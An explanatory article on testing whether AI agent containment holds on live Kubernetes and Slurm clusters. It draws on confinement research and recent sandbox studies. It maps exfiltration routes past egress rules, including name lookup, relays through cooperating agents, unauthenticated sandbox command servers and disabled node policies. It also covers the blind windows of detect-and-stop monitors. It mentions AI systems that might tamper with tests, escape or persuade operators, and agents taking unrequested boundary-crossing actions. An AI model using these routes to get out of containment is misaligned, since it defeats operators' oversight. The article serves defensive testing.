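# Testing Whether AI Containment Holds: How to Design, Check and Report Attack Tests on Live Clusters

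## What is a containment claim, and what does it mean to test one?

In computing, containment means running a program so that it can affect only a chosen part of the world. The boundary separates what the program may affect from what it may not. Web browsers contain the pages they load, and cloud companies contain each customer's programs. AI agents are a newer kind of program to contain. They are language models that write code, run commands and call other software with little supervision.

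A containment claim states that a given attacker, in a given configuration and within a given budget, cannot cause a named effect outside the boundary. To test the claim, a tester acts as the attacker on the running system, tries to cause the effect, and records whether it happens. People often shorten the claim to "the agent is sandboxed", which can't be tested because it doesn't specify who is attacking, what they start with, or what would count as getting out.

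### From confinement to containment

The problem is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data back to the program's owner. If the program did its job badly, the customer would have wrong outputs as evidence, but Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign. A log that shows nothing unusual is therefore poor evidence of confinement.

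Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a file that the program's owner collects later. Less obviously, the program can encode data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson sorted these routes into storage channels, legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information at all.

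Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to block them. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even the routine work an operating system does on a program's behalf can leak information. He settled for a weaker rule, under which every program the confined one calls must be either confined too or trusted by the customer. The trusted programs must then block every channel, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel was too burdensome, the customer could limit how much information it carried. A containment claim still rests on a list of trusted parts, and sometimes the accurate figure for leakage is a small amount rather than zero.

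Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) applied the idea to AI, defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposing a protocol that might delay harm from a superintelligent system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) argued that testing an AI of human level or above could itself be unsafe, because the AI might tamper with its tests, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Lampson did not face this difficulty.

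A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) turned to engineering and divided the work into seven parts: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation, which means staying secure when one component has a vulnerability. It also graded containment by how much it burdens the researcher. Heavy containment should withstand any attack that seems theoretically possible, for instance by letting the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Medium containment adds a modest burden. Light containment, which is how AI agents are usually housed today, is inexpensive and convenient enough for people who doubt that they need it, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes.

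Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked up had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They also considered unplugging the network cable insufficient, because it does not protect the monitors, the hardware or the integrity of the test. Their guidelines provide a threat model, which states the attacker's access, knowledge, goals and limits. They also call for review by many independent experts, because anyone can design a lock that they cannot pick themselves. Apart from the database search, the guidelines rest on argument rather than experiment.

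### What the parts do, and what they share

To understand most isolation tools, you need to know about the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel. The underlying machine is called the host. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the standard definition of an attack surface, which is all the interactions a malicious application can have with the rest of the system. Isolation tools differ in how much of that surface they leave open.

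A **container** is a group of ordinary processes to which the host's kernel shows a restricted view, with its own files, process list and network addresses. Filters can also forbid some system calls. Containers start quickly and use little extra memory, but they share the kernel with the host. The developers of gVisor, an open-source isolation tool, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". They are promoting an alternative, but real cases support their claim. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, lists a 2024 flaw, since patched, in a component that starts containers for many agent sandboxes. A crafted container could use the flaw to reach the host's files.

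A **virtual machine** has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates that kernel from the host, so the virtual machine and the host share the physical hardware and the hypervisor but not the operating system. Running a virtual machine requires setting aside memory in advance and booting a second operating system.

A **user-space kernel**, such as gVisor, sits between these designs. gVisor runs on the host as an ordinary program, handles the workload's system calls itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Its developers say an attacker must break both gVisor and the Linux kernel, which share no code. They also acknowledge that attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour remain possible, because the workload still shares the processor with its neighbours, and that gVisor doesn't help if a flaw higher up causes the container to start without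 it.

These tools all separate a program from its host, but none of them by itself keeps the program off the internet. A workload in a flawless virtual machine can still send data anywhere if it has an open network connection.

An **orchestrator** decides which machine in a cluster runs which job. Kubernetes places containers, in small groups called pods, on machines called nodes, and restarts them when they fail. Slurm, common on research clusters, queues jobs and assigns processors to them. Neither is a containment barrier in itself. An orchestrator runs different people's workloads on the same machines, and it adds shared services and a control interface that a contained program might attack. Babcock and colleagues expected clusters to be the main difficulty in adapting existing sandboxes, since none of the tools they reviewed was designed for them.

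An **egress rule** governs egress, the network traffic that leaves the contained environment. In Kubernetes an operator writes the rule as a "network policy", and a separate piece of software, the network plugin, enforces it. The division matters a good deal. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the project's documentation page for version 1.36:

- Pods may open any outbound connection until a policy restricts them, and a policy has no effect on a cluster whose plugin does not implement it.
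- A rule that denies everything is certain to block only three transport protocols (TCP, UDP and SCTP). For others the behaviour depends on the plugin.
- A pod can always exchange traffic with the node on which it runs.
- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and the Kubernetes interface offers no way to tell exactly when processing has finished.
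- When a policy changes, the plugin determines whether connections that are already open survive.

This is all documented behaviour, but it means an operator can truthfully say "we have a deny-all egress policy" about a cluster whose workloads still send traffic out. A test therefore has to exercise the enforcement path, meaning the deployed components that an action must pass through and that can block or stop it, because the text of the rule is only an instruction to those components.

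### Preventing an act, or catching it

An egress rule prevents an act by dropping the packet, whereas a monitor detects the packet and then kills the workload that sent it. Babcock and colleagues called such monitors tripwires. They wanted tripwires in addition to barriers, because a tripwire penalizes a failed attempt and keeps an AI from building up progress towards a breakout. They also predicted that developers would ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to raise false alarms.

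Detect-and-stop containment always leaves a time window. Its length is the sum of three delays:

*w* = *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop)

If data can leave at a rate *r* and the stop takes effect after a window *w*, up to *r* × *w* can be lost. On a link of one gigabit per second, a five-second window can let out 625 megabytes. Many forbidden effects need far less data. A password fits in one packet, and killing the sender does not recall it. A control of this kind can support the claim that no connection lasts longer than five seconds, but not the claim that nothing gets out.

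Undoing the damage afterwards has the same limit. Rashidi describes a sandbox that bundles an agent's actions into reversible units. Its designers report a 100% success rate for rollback in their own evaluation. Rollback can restore files inside the boundary, but it cannot recall a message that somebody outside has already received.

Preventive controls can also have windows, when the system checks a condition at one moment and acts on it at another. Rashidi gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. The Kubernetes pod that starts before its policy takes effect has a similar gap. Engineers can close these gaps by changing the order of events. For example, once a conforming plugin has processed a policy, it isolates every new pod before the pod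 starts. Reordering doesn't help a monitor that must detect an act before it can respond. A tripwire could respond to preparations instead, but it would then have to detect a plan, and in 2017 Babcock and colleagues did not yet think it feasible to design such tripwires in detail.

### Filling in the claim

Suppose a company lets an AI agent analyse customer records on a Kubernetes cluster. The agent writes programs and runs them in a pod that must not reach the internet. If the company says the agent is "sandboxed", it could mean that the agent runs in a container, that an egress rule exists, or only that someone told the model to stay offline.

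Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a stricter form. The claimant names the system, the test apparatus, the assumptions, the means of intervention and the method of measurement, and then asserts a property only over the attacks that somebody actually ran, with the uncertainty stated. What this implies for deployment is a separate claim, which needs its own justification. Their framework is a synthesis of earlier literature with worked examples, and they report no new success rates, so its value lies in the discipline it imposes. Cut down to containment, and with invented numbers, the company's claim might look like this:

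| Field | Agent workload that must not reach the internet |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The agent's own model, with instructions to get data out and a description of the cluster |
| Starting access | Full control inside one pod; no credentials for the control interface |
| Configuration | One named cluster on Kubernetes 1.36, with a named plugin version, gVisor, and a deny-all egress policy with an exception for name lookup |
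| Attack budget | 20 attempts of up to 8 hours, at most 4 at a time, and 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in total |
| Forbidden effect | Data from the workload arrive at any address outside the cluster, by any protocol and through any intermediary |
| Time limit | No arrival at any moment from the pod's start to its deletion |

The claim is now testable because a single packet in the wrong place would refute it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) defines success in its benchmark just as narrowly, as reading one file on the host.

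Small changes in the fields produce different claims. For example, a deny-all egress policy also blocks DNS, the service that turns a site's name into a network address, so an operator whose programs need DNS has to make an exception for it. If the lookup service forwards queries to outside servers, the workload has a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill in his example. If the company had written "the pod opens no outside connection", the claim could hold even while data left through the lookup service. The words "through any intermediary" extend the claim to that service, so under Lampson's rule the company must either confine the service or give reasons to trust it.

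The configuration field limits how long the claim holds, because upgrading the plugin replaces part of the enforcement path and the old result no longer describes the cluster. With a budget, "cannot" means that the attacker did not succeed with these resources, which a tester can observe. If the company does not intend to test attacks through the processor's behaviour or attempts to persuade its staff, it should say so in the claim from the start. If it relies on a monitor instead of a rule, the last two rows have to change to something like "no outside connection stays open for more than five seconds".

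### Whether it can, whether it tries, whether the boundary holds

A containment claim is a claim that a particular boundary stops an attacker who is trying to get past it. When people ask whether an agent is safely contained, they often confuse this with two other questions. The first is whether the model could break out of a container if there were a weakness to find, and the second is whether it tries to break out during ordinary work, when nobody has asked it to.

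Evidence on one question is poor evidence on the others. Suppose the company's agent completes thousands of routine tasks and never attempts an outside connection. That is evidence about the agent, but the record would look the same if the cluster had no working plugin. Marchand and colleagues measured ability by planting known weaknesses and leaving out active monitoring, so an escape in their benchmark does not show that the company's cluster has such a weakness. A boundary that withstood a weak model may also fail against a stronger one.

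An agent can try to cross a containment boundary without malice. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. An agent that looks online for a missing software package, for example, still crosses the company's boundary. Rashidi rightly argues that a well-aligned model can still do something dangerous if its surroundings permit it, and that hijacking a model achieves nothing if the execution layer blocks the action.

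For this reason, a boundary test assumes the intent to break out and instructs the attacker to do so. Babcock and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about an AI's drive to escape. They argued that even if the theory behind this drive is false, it serves as a sort of upper bound on how hard the containment problem is. Because the test assumes intent, its result can't be used to estimate how often the company's agent would try to reach the internet on a normal working day, and therefore how often an incident would occur.

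## What does a live cluster reveal that a design review or a simulation misses?

The company with the customer-records agent could look for a way past its egress rule by reading its diagrams, attacking a simulated cluster, or sending packets from a pod in the live cluster. Each method covers a different amount of the enforcement path, and the tester has to assume that any component it leaves out works.

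| Kind of evidence | What runs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written walkthrough | Nothing | An attack that no planned control addresses | Whether the controls exist or work |
| Configuration review | Nothing; a reviewer reads the deployed settings | A missing or contradictory setting | Whether the components obey the settings |
| Replay in a harness | Some of the real code, with stand-ins for the rest | Errors of logic and timing, as often as the tester likes | Anything that depends on the missing parts |
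| Real path on one node | The deployed control on a real operating system | Whether an attack takes effect on that machine | Scheduling, and traffic between machines |
| Real path on several nodes | Also the orchestrator, the cluster network and other workloads | Routes from one workload to another | Behaviour under full load |
| Production | The whole path under real demand | Overload, drift and rare configurations | Attacks that nobody has tried or recorded |

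Normal production use exercises the most components, but it usually involves no attacker, so it can be worse evidence of whether containment holds than a staged attack on a single machine.

### Reading the design and the settings

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) relies entirely on written walkthroughs to examine a framework for containing agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. The framework lists ten classes of threat and seven technical layers of control, with a governance layer across them. A table shows which layers address each threat, and every threat has at least two. Podala Narasimha then traces four attacks through the design. In one, an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout service. The attack would have to get past three barriers: the separation between the agent that reads logs and the agent that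 plans, a gateway that inspects each tool call, and an admission policy, which is a rule that Kubernetes applies to each requested change.

Podala Narasimha reports no red-team exercise or attack-success rates, and acknowledges that the table reflects judgement rather than measurement. The work is still useful to testers because it lists the barriers they should try to break.

A careful reader can also find faults at this level. The admission policy printed as an example applies only to requests from accounts in the agents' own namespace (a named division of a cluster). But in the reference architecture the agents have no route to Kubernetes' control interface, and tool servers in a different namespace make the changes for them. The printed policy would therefore not apply to the request in the walkthrough. The description of the full architecture does call for policies that also match the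 tool servers, so only the example has the gap. An operator who copied the example would still have two barriers, where the walkthrough counts three. Podala Narasimha proposes disabling the layers above each enforcement point and checking that the remaining one stops the attack alone, which would expose the gap.

A configuration review examines what the operator has deployed, and it is good at finding missing controls. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents on a shared Kubernetes cluster. Its settings alone show that the agents' code runs as root, in containers that share the node's kernel, with no filter on system calls. A review can also catch controls that interfere with each other. Adding gVisor to Sandman would count as an extra barrier in a coverage table, but it could weaken the guard on outbound traffic,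 because gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that the guard relies on.

### Sandman's live checks

Sandman's outbound guard is a set of packet-filter rules that a short-lived setup container installs in a pod. The rules block all outgoing traffic except replies and traffic within the pod. A separate component, the provider, creates and labels the pods. One label marks a pod as denied egress.

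Yan and colleagues ran a live check of their system for grading coding tasks. All six pods carried the egress-denied label, but all six reached the internet because their provider only attached the label. Only a patched version of the provider, which Amazon had used in two of four large training campaigns, installed the guard that enforces it.

The namespace already held 2,540 other pods with the same label, and every one of them had the guard, so an auditor who inspected each running pod would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in one way of creating pods, and it appeared only when somebody created new pods that way and tried to connect out. A reviewer of the provider's code could also have found it, but only by knowing that more than one version was in use. The configuration field of a containment claim therefore has to name the software that creates the workload as well as the rules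 that are supposed to apply to it. The provider now refuses to attach the label unless it also installs the rules, and the new version passed controlled connection tests.

In a separate live check, an unrelated pod on another node sent commands to sandboxes that did have the outbound guard. The sandboxes ran them because the small server that executes an agent's commands in each sandbox had no authentication. Yan and colleagues point out that someone with this access to a grading sandbox could change its files, and so change the reward that a model receives in training. The same access could also give a sandbox an indirect route to the internet, which they do not discuss. The outbound guard permits replies, so a sandbox that cannot open any connection can still answer a pod that connects to it, and that pod may have internet access. A test of the egress rule from inside the sandbox would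 miss this route because the other pod opens the connection.

Each of Amazon's sandboxes now has its own token, which a caller must present for everything except health checks, and a second guard restricts who may connect. With both guards, the median time to create a sandbox rises from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Yan and colleagues tested only their own pods and do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. Pods without the outbound guard could reach the cloud service that issues credentials to the machine, but the team deliberately did not test whether those credentials gave access to anything.

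Production use had not revealed the open command server. Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for the four campaigns, and every sandbox lacked inbound protection. Yan and colleagues observed no exploitation, but they did not audit for it, and the sandboxes kept no request logs. Lampson's point that a leak generally leaves no sign applies here.

Overload did show up in production. Kubernetes can consult outside services, called admission webhooks, before it accepts a new pod. In one campaign these webhooks became unreachable, and Yan and colleagues blame them for 99.5% of the failures to obtain a sandbox. Those pods never started, which is safe for containment. But Kubernetes lets the operator choose whether an unreachable webhook blocks a request or lets it through. If the operator has chosen to let requests through, a containment rule enforced by a webhook could stop being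 applied when the cluster is busiest, and a test on a quiet cluster would not show this.

### A model of a sandbox against the real one

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compares a simulation with the real control, case by case. The system places a policy gate between an AI agent and a Windows machine, and an operating-system sandbox confines whatever the gate lets through. Jing first estimated the sandbox's effect with a behavioural model, a set of rules about what the sandbox would refuse. The model predicted that 9 of 117 workable attempts to get around the gate (7.7%) would succeed.

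Jing then ran 94 payloads, all of which the policy should have refused, against the real sandbox. Twenty-eight of them gave no usable evidence about it:

- 11 ran but had no effect.
- 10 could not run in the test layout.
- The agent itself declined 5.
- 2 were inconclusive.

Of the remaining 66, the sandbox's tool or shell layer refused 57, its approval step refused 4, and 5 (7.6%) took effect.

Only one of the five was a true escape, or 1.5% of the 66. Three payloads deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits changes. Another result was contaminated because the agent had created its own scratch files. The remaining payload deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, on a different disk volume, and the system reported success with no sign of a denial.

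The behavioural model assumed that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there. The real sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every volume, but it blocked deletions only on the volume that held the workspace. Running the model more often would not have revealed the error, because the false assumption was one of the model's rules.

The close match between the two headline rates, 7.7% and 7.6%, is a coincidence. They come from different sets of payloads, and on the 66 that Jing could evaluate, the model predicted 3.0%. Among all 94 payloads, the model predicted five successes and five occurred, but none of the predicted successes was among them. Jing reports that the model and sandbox agreed on 89.4% of the 94. All 84 of those cases were attacks that failed in both, and a model that always predicted failure would have agreed on 89. When attacks rarely succeed,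 overall agreement is a poor measure of whether a simulation can find the ones that do.

Jing found four other defects in the same system's implementation, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made part of the gate crash. The system treated each crash as a refusal, so the error looked like extra strictness in the overall figures. Before Jing added a lock, the audit log was complete when actions came one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. A tester who relied on that log under realistic load could have missed a breach.

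Jing tested a relocated copy of the deployment on one machine, because payloads that could delete files outside the workspace might have destroyed the gate under test. The result is good evidence about that sandbox, but it can't show what happens between the nodes of a cluster, where Yan and colleagues found the open command server.

### What live testing costs

A live cluster changes while the tester is measuring it. Yan and colleagues raised the number of sandboxes in steps, and every step above 99 fell within a 2.2-hour period in which 19–25% of new pods failed their first attempt to get a network address. They could not tell whether the growing number of sandboxes or the state of the cluster caused these failures. In a later experiment on spreading pods across nodes, they completed only two of twelve planned conditions before failures in other tenants' work triggered their stopping rule.

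Results on a live cluster also vary from run to run. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) introduce faults into a running cluster and score an AI agent from 0 to 1 on how well it repairs them. They tested whether records of past incidents helped the agent. For one type of fault, the estimated improvement was 0.17 after three runs, 0.09 with 20 runs in each condition, and −0.03 with 40. This is not a security test, but anyone who compares two defences on a live cluster has the same statistical problem.

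The scores for a single fault had a standard deviation *σ* of 0.10 to 0.16. The uncertainty of an average over *n* runs is

standard error = *σ* / √*n*

The average of three runs has an uncertainty of 0.06 to 0.09, and the difference between two such averages is even more uncertain. Odmark and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs per condition, which takes time. One set of 360 runs lasted more than 26 hours.

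This kind of noise matters less for a strict containment claim, because a single confirmed breach disproves the claim no matter how much the other runs varied. The number of runs becomes important when a tester wants to estimate how often an attack works or claim that one defence is better than another.

Live tests can also harm people who have no part in them. One evaluation at Amazon requested sandboxes without a rate limit, which overloaded the admission webhooks and disrupted other jobs on the cluster. Yan and colleagues put the loss at up to 1,145 GPU-hours. Jing had a smaller accident during a positive control, in which the payloads ran without the sandbox. Two payloads reached the live deployment over a network share and deleted a protected file. Jing's monitoring detected the change, and the file was recoverable.

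### When a deterministic harness is the better instrument

A deterministic harness replaces part of the system with a stand-in that responds the same way every time. It suits faults that depend on the exact order of events, which may occur only rarely on a live cluster and which testers can't trigger there on demand.

Sandman had a fault of this type. If a program cancelled its request for a sandbox at the wrong moment, Kubernetes could create the sandbox anyway, with no program responsible for shutting it down. At the end of a stress test on the cluster, Kubernetes had 5,904 pods left to clear up, of which at least 4,181 were surplus. The test showed that the problem was real, but it didn't show which moments caused it. The fault weakens any containment control that works by stopping a job, because a sandbox may start after the job has been stopped.

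Yan and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for Kubernetes' control interface that could hold back or falsify a response at a chosen point. They tested four versions of the code at 25 points under two versions of Python, repeating each combination 20 times, for 4,000 trials in all. The final version left no ownerless pods in its 1,000 trials. One rejected version deleted someone else's pod in all 40 trials of a particular conflict. Running those trials on the shared cluster could have destroyed another team's work.

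The harness ran the provider's real code and simulated only its surroundings. Jing's behavioural model simulated the sandbox, which was the control being tested, so its results could only reflect what its designer already believed about the sandbox. A harness is therefore generally suited to testing the code it runs, but not the parts it simulates. The company with the deny-all egress rule could use one to check that its software never requests a pod before it has requested the rule, whatever fails in between, but not to find out whether the network plugin drops the packets.

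Yan and colleagues also list what their stand-in leaves out, including admission checks, scheduling, address assignment, image downloads and competition for resources. They followed the 4,000 trials with 25 on the real cluster, and none left a pod behind. Twenty-five trials are far too few to search for timing faults, but they exercised the parts the stand-in leaves out.

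## How should attack scenarios be chosen and written down?

A test covers only the attacks that somebody chose to run, however realistic the cluster is. For example, a plan that tested only outgoing connections would have missed the open command server in Amazon's sandboxes. Testers should therefore choose routes before techniques. An attack scenario is one attempt to breach the boundary, with a specified starting position, goal and test of success. Each scenario should belong to a route the testers have named.

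### From the forbidden effect to a list of routes

The company with the customer-records agent has already named its forbidden effect, the arrival of workload data at any address outside the cluster. The testers can work outward from the data. They list everything the workload can write to or influence, ask who or what reads each item, and then ask the same about each reader. Every trail that leads out of the cluster is a route. The company's list might look like this, including the routes that nobody will test:

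| Route | How data could cross the boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | The pod contacts an outside address | 3: common protocols, protocols the policy may not block, and the pod's first moments |
| Incoming connections | A pod with internet access connects in and carries the reply away | 1 |
| Name lookup | The lookup service forwards queries to outside servers | 1 |
| Files | A backup or another job copies a shared file out | 1 |
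| Credentials | A token within reach opens a service that can send data | 1 |
| Orchestrator | The workload causes a new pod to start without the egress policy | 1 |
| Other agents | An agent with permitted internet access passes the data on | 1 |
| The model | An outside provider receives whatever the model reads | None: the company moves the model into the cluster |
| People | An employee forwards something the agent produced | None: the claim excludes it |
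| Shared hardware | A neighbouring workload infers data from the processor's behaviour | None: the claim excludes it |

The row for the model changes the design before anyone runs an attack. If an outside provider hosts the model, every customer record the model reads leaves the cluster in normal use, and the claim is false as written. The company must either host the model itself or name the provider as a permitted recipient. Podala Narasimha lists the connection to the model among the risks that remain after all seven layers of control, because an agent has to reach its model. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this connection is encrypted and operators have to allow it, so network monitoring reveals little.

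The list of scenarios depends on the site. Li and colleagues note that on research clusters that run Slurm, shared file systems usually organise access by user and not by project, so an agent working on one project can read the data of every other project its user belongs to. Jobs from different users may also share a temporary directory on the same node. A tester who used only the Kubernetes table above would miss both risks.

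### Three ways to find scenarios

Testers can use catalogues of known attacks instead of relying on memory. Two that cover containers are Microsoft's threat matrix for Kubernetes and ATT&CK for Containers, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Both sort techniques into columns by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining first access or moving to another machine.

A catalogue is biased towards attacks that somebody has already noticed. Ante and Bajzek (2021), in *The evolution of a matrix*, explain that ATT&CK concentrates on techniques seen in real attacks, whereas many entries in Microsoft's matrix came from research. The published ATT&CK matrix therefore left out the poisoning of a cluster's name-lookup service, which was possible but had not yet been seen in the wild. Recorded attacks also reflect the motives of the attackers. In the campaign that Ante and Bajzek use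 as their example, the attackers wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and such attackers have little reason to smuggle data out of a sealed pod.

This bias matters for the company's claim because MITRE's ATT&CK matrix for containers, which has 38 entries in ten columns, has no column for collecting data, controlling a compromised machine from outside, or exfiltration. The ATT&CK matrix for ordinary company networks has all three. The company could run a test for every entry in the containers matrix and still have no column for the effect it promised to prevent.

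Another approach is to derive the attacks from the defence's mechanisms. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied four open-source AI agents that run on a user's own machine. They listed nine protection mechanisms from operating-system security, such as process isolation and network filtering, and designed 16 attacks to check how well the agents implement them. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, the best known of the four, although its developers publish a formal threat model.

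The method worked because Pirch and colleagues took their list of mechanisms from operating systems rather than from the products' feature lists, so a successful attack could reveal a mechanism that a product lacked. For example, none of the four agents isolates one user's session from another's, and all four leaked data between users. But the 16 attacks fall under only five of the nine mechanisms. Application-level privileges, for instance, has no attack of its own. Pirch and colleagues say that the attacks are not exhaustive and that withstanding them would not show an agent to be secure.

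### When the suite mirrors the defence

The method becomes circular when the same people draw up a list of attacks, build a detector for each one, and then test the defence with that list. Suppose there are *n* attacks and each has exactly one detector. If the detectors work as programmed, then

detection rate with every detector = *n* / *n* = 100%

detection rate with one detector removed = (*n* − 1) / *n*

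Li and colleagues tested AEGIS, their system for monitoring AI agents on research clusters, on four attack classes from their own threat model. In a controlled harness, the full system detected all four. Removing any one of four specialised checks lowered the detection rate to 75%, and the missed attack was always the one matching the removed check. They interpret this as evidence that the checks complement each other. But the 75% follows from the number of attacks tested, and ten attacks with ten matching checks would have given 90%. The result does show that, in the harness, no attack had a second check to catch it if the first one failed.

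Li and colleagues also compared AEGIS with four other kinds of defence on the same four attacks. None of the others detected more than two, but they had not been built around this list. A circular suite is still useful for checking whether a new version has broken something that used to work, but not for estimating how the defence will do against an attack that its builders did not think of.

### Working backwards from the attacker's goal

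The route list above starts from the attacker's goal instead. Security engineers often draw such a list as an attack tree, with the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. This keeps the test tied to the claim, but the result depends on which routes the person drawing the tree thinks of and which branches they follow to the end.

Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022), in *Learning State Machines to Monitor and Detect Anomalies on a Kubernetes Cluster*, combined goals with a catalogue. They took four attacker goals from an industry group's attack trees: keeping a foothold in the cluster, denying service, running malicious code, and reading sensitive data. They then used Microsoft's matrix to build three scenarios, which they ran on a test cluster with three worker nodes while ordinary users were active. Their detector caught all three, but no scenario aimed to read sensitive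 data, the goal closest to the company's claim. Podala Narasimha's framework has a similar gap, because its four walkthroughs illustrate only six of its ten classes of threat. The threats without a walkthrough include an agent that acts with more authority than the user who asked and an agent that impersonates another.

To test a containment claim, testers should start with the attacker's goal, because only the goal determines which routes matter. They can then check their list of routes against a catalogue of attacks and a list of mechanisms to find routes they have missed. If an entry fits none of the listed routes, either the list of routes is incomplete or the entry is irrelevant to the claim, and the testers should record which.

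### Chained attacks and layers that have already fallen

Most of the scenarios so far involve one direct attempt, but real attacks often combine several weaknesses. In one scenario that Cao and colleagues ran, the attacker exploited a flaw in a web application, moved to a more privileged pod, took over the node, and left behind a container that would survive even a rebuild of the cluster.

Pirch and colleagues ruled such chains out of scope, arguing that developers must first stop the most direct attacks, which would also reduce the number of workable chains. That is sensible for the agents they tested, since at least seven direct attacks succeeded against each one. It is less suitable for a containment claim, because if every direct attack fails, an attacker would obviously try a chain next.

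Chains are hard to test from the beginning because a failure at an early stage hides everything behind it. Suppose an attacker breaks the outer layer in 5% of attempts. In 20 attempts, the company's whole budget, the expected number that even reach the second layer is one. The chance that none does is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So there is more than a one-in-three chance that the second layer is never tested, and a report of "20 attempts, no breach" would look the same whether it was tested or not. Testers can fix this with an assumed-breach scenario, in which they start the attacker behind one layer and check whether the next layer holds. Marchand and colleagues also sort the tasks in their escape benchmark by layer.

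Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, build this assumption into their threat model. Airlock runs an AI agent in one virtual machine and puts the software that enforces the rules in another, with hardware features isolating each machine from the other and from the host. The assumed attacker has already escaped the agent's sandbox and controls the kernel of the agent's machine. The host may be malicious too, and may cooperate with the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues then claim different things for different failures:

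- If the agent's machine has fallen, its file and network requests are still subject to the user's policy.
- If the agent finds a network path that avoids the enforcing machine, it still cannot obtain the user's credentials.
- If the enforcing machine itself falls, the log up to that point survives, except for some records from the last few seconds.

Each of these is a separate claim and needs its own starting position. *Airlock* supports them with an analysis of the design, and its experiments measure speed, so a tester would still have to run the attacks. Abdollahi and colleagues also explicitly exclude some attacks, such as denial of service and the misuse of remote services that the policy permits. For the company, misuse of permitted services would be a separate attack route.

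Applying the method to the company's cluster shows that a single break can defeat both gVisor and the egress rule. Suppose the attacker has broken through gVisor and controls the node's kernel. Network plugins usually enforce their policies on the node itself, so the attacker could also switch off the egress rule. Unless the company adds a firewall outside the node, it can make no egress claim for this starting position, and it should say so rather than spend budget on the test.

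An assumed-breach result shows only whether one layer held when another was assumed to have fallen. Testers can multiply the success rates of separate stages only if each rate takes into account how the attacker reached that stage. An attacker who is given a position has also set off no alarms reaching it, which makes the test harder for a defence that relies on early detection.

EU financial regulators use a related device called a "leg-up", which is help that a firm gives testers when they cannot get further on their own. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), some financial firms must undergo staged attacks on their live systems, with an active phase of at least 12 weeks. The written plan must cover leg-ups, and the firm's control team and the authority must approve it before testing starts. The company could do the same on a smaller scale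 by deciding in advance that an attacker who has not passed gVisor after a stated number of hours receives a position behind it.

### When agents cooperate

An attacker can use two cooperating agents at once. In an example from Li and colleagues, one hijacked agent leaves sensitive data in a shared location, and another collects the data and sends it out over its own permitted connection. Each agent's behaviour may look harmless on its own. AEGIS checks whether one agent reads a path within an adjustable time window after another has written to it.

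When a test involves two agents, the scenario has to specify which of them the attacker controls. If the attacker controls both, the test measures whether anything can pass between them. If the attacker controls only one and must persuade the other to help, the result also depends on how easily the second model can be misled, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that the boundary holds. To support a containment claim, the company should assume that the attacker controls both agents, for the same reason that it assumes the intent to break out.

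### The scenario record

Before a run, the testers should write down enough for someone else to repeat it and judge the outcome. The table below shows two records for the company's cluster. The attacker chooses the method of attack.

| Field | Name lookup | Relay through a second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | No workload data reach an outside address, through any intermediary | The same |
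| Starting access | Full control inside one pod; no credentials for the control interface | The same, plus control of an agent that answers customers' emails |
| Attacker knowledge | A full description of the cluster, including the egress policy and its exception | The same, plus the second agent's permissions |
| Configuration version | Kubernetes 1.36; named versions of the plugin, gVisor and lookup service; its forwarding settings | The same, plus the second agent's version and storage settings |
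| Goal | Get one marked, artificial customer record out | The same |
| Success signal | The record arrives at a lookup server that the testers run outside the cluster | The record arrives in a mailbox that the testers own |
| Budget | 2 attempts of up to 8 hours; 5 million tokens | The same, shared between the two agents |
| Stop condition | Confirmed arrival, exhausted budget, or any effect on another team's work | The same |

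The knowledge field should describe a well-informed attacker. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the source code and the default configuration, including where the files and logs are. A defence that holds only because the attacker did not know a file's location might fail once someone publishes the documentation.

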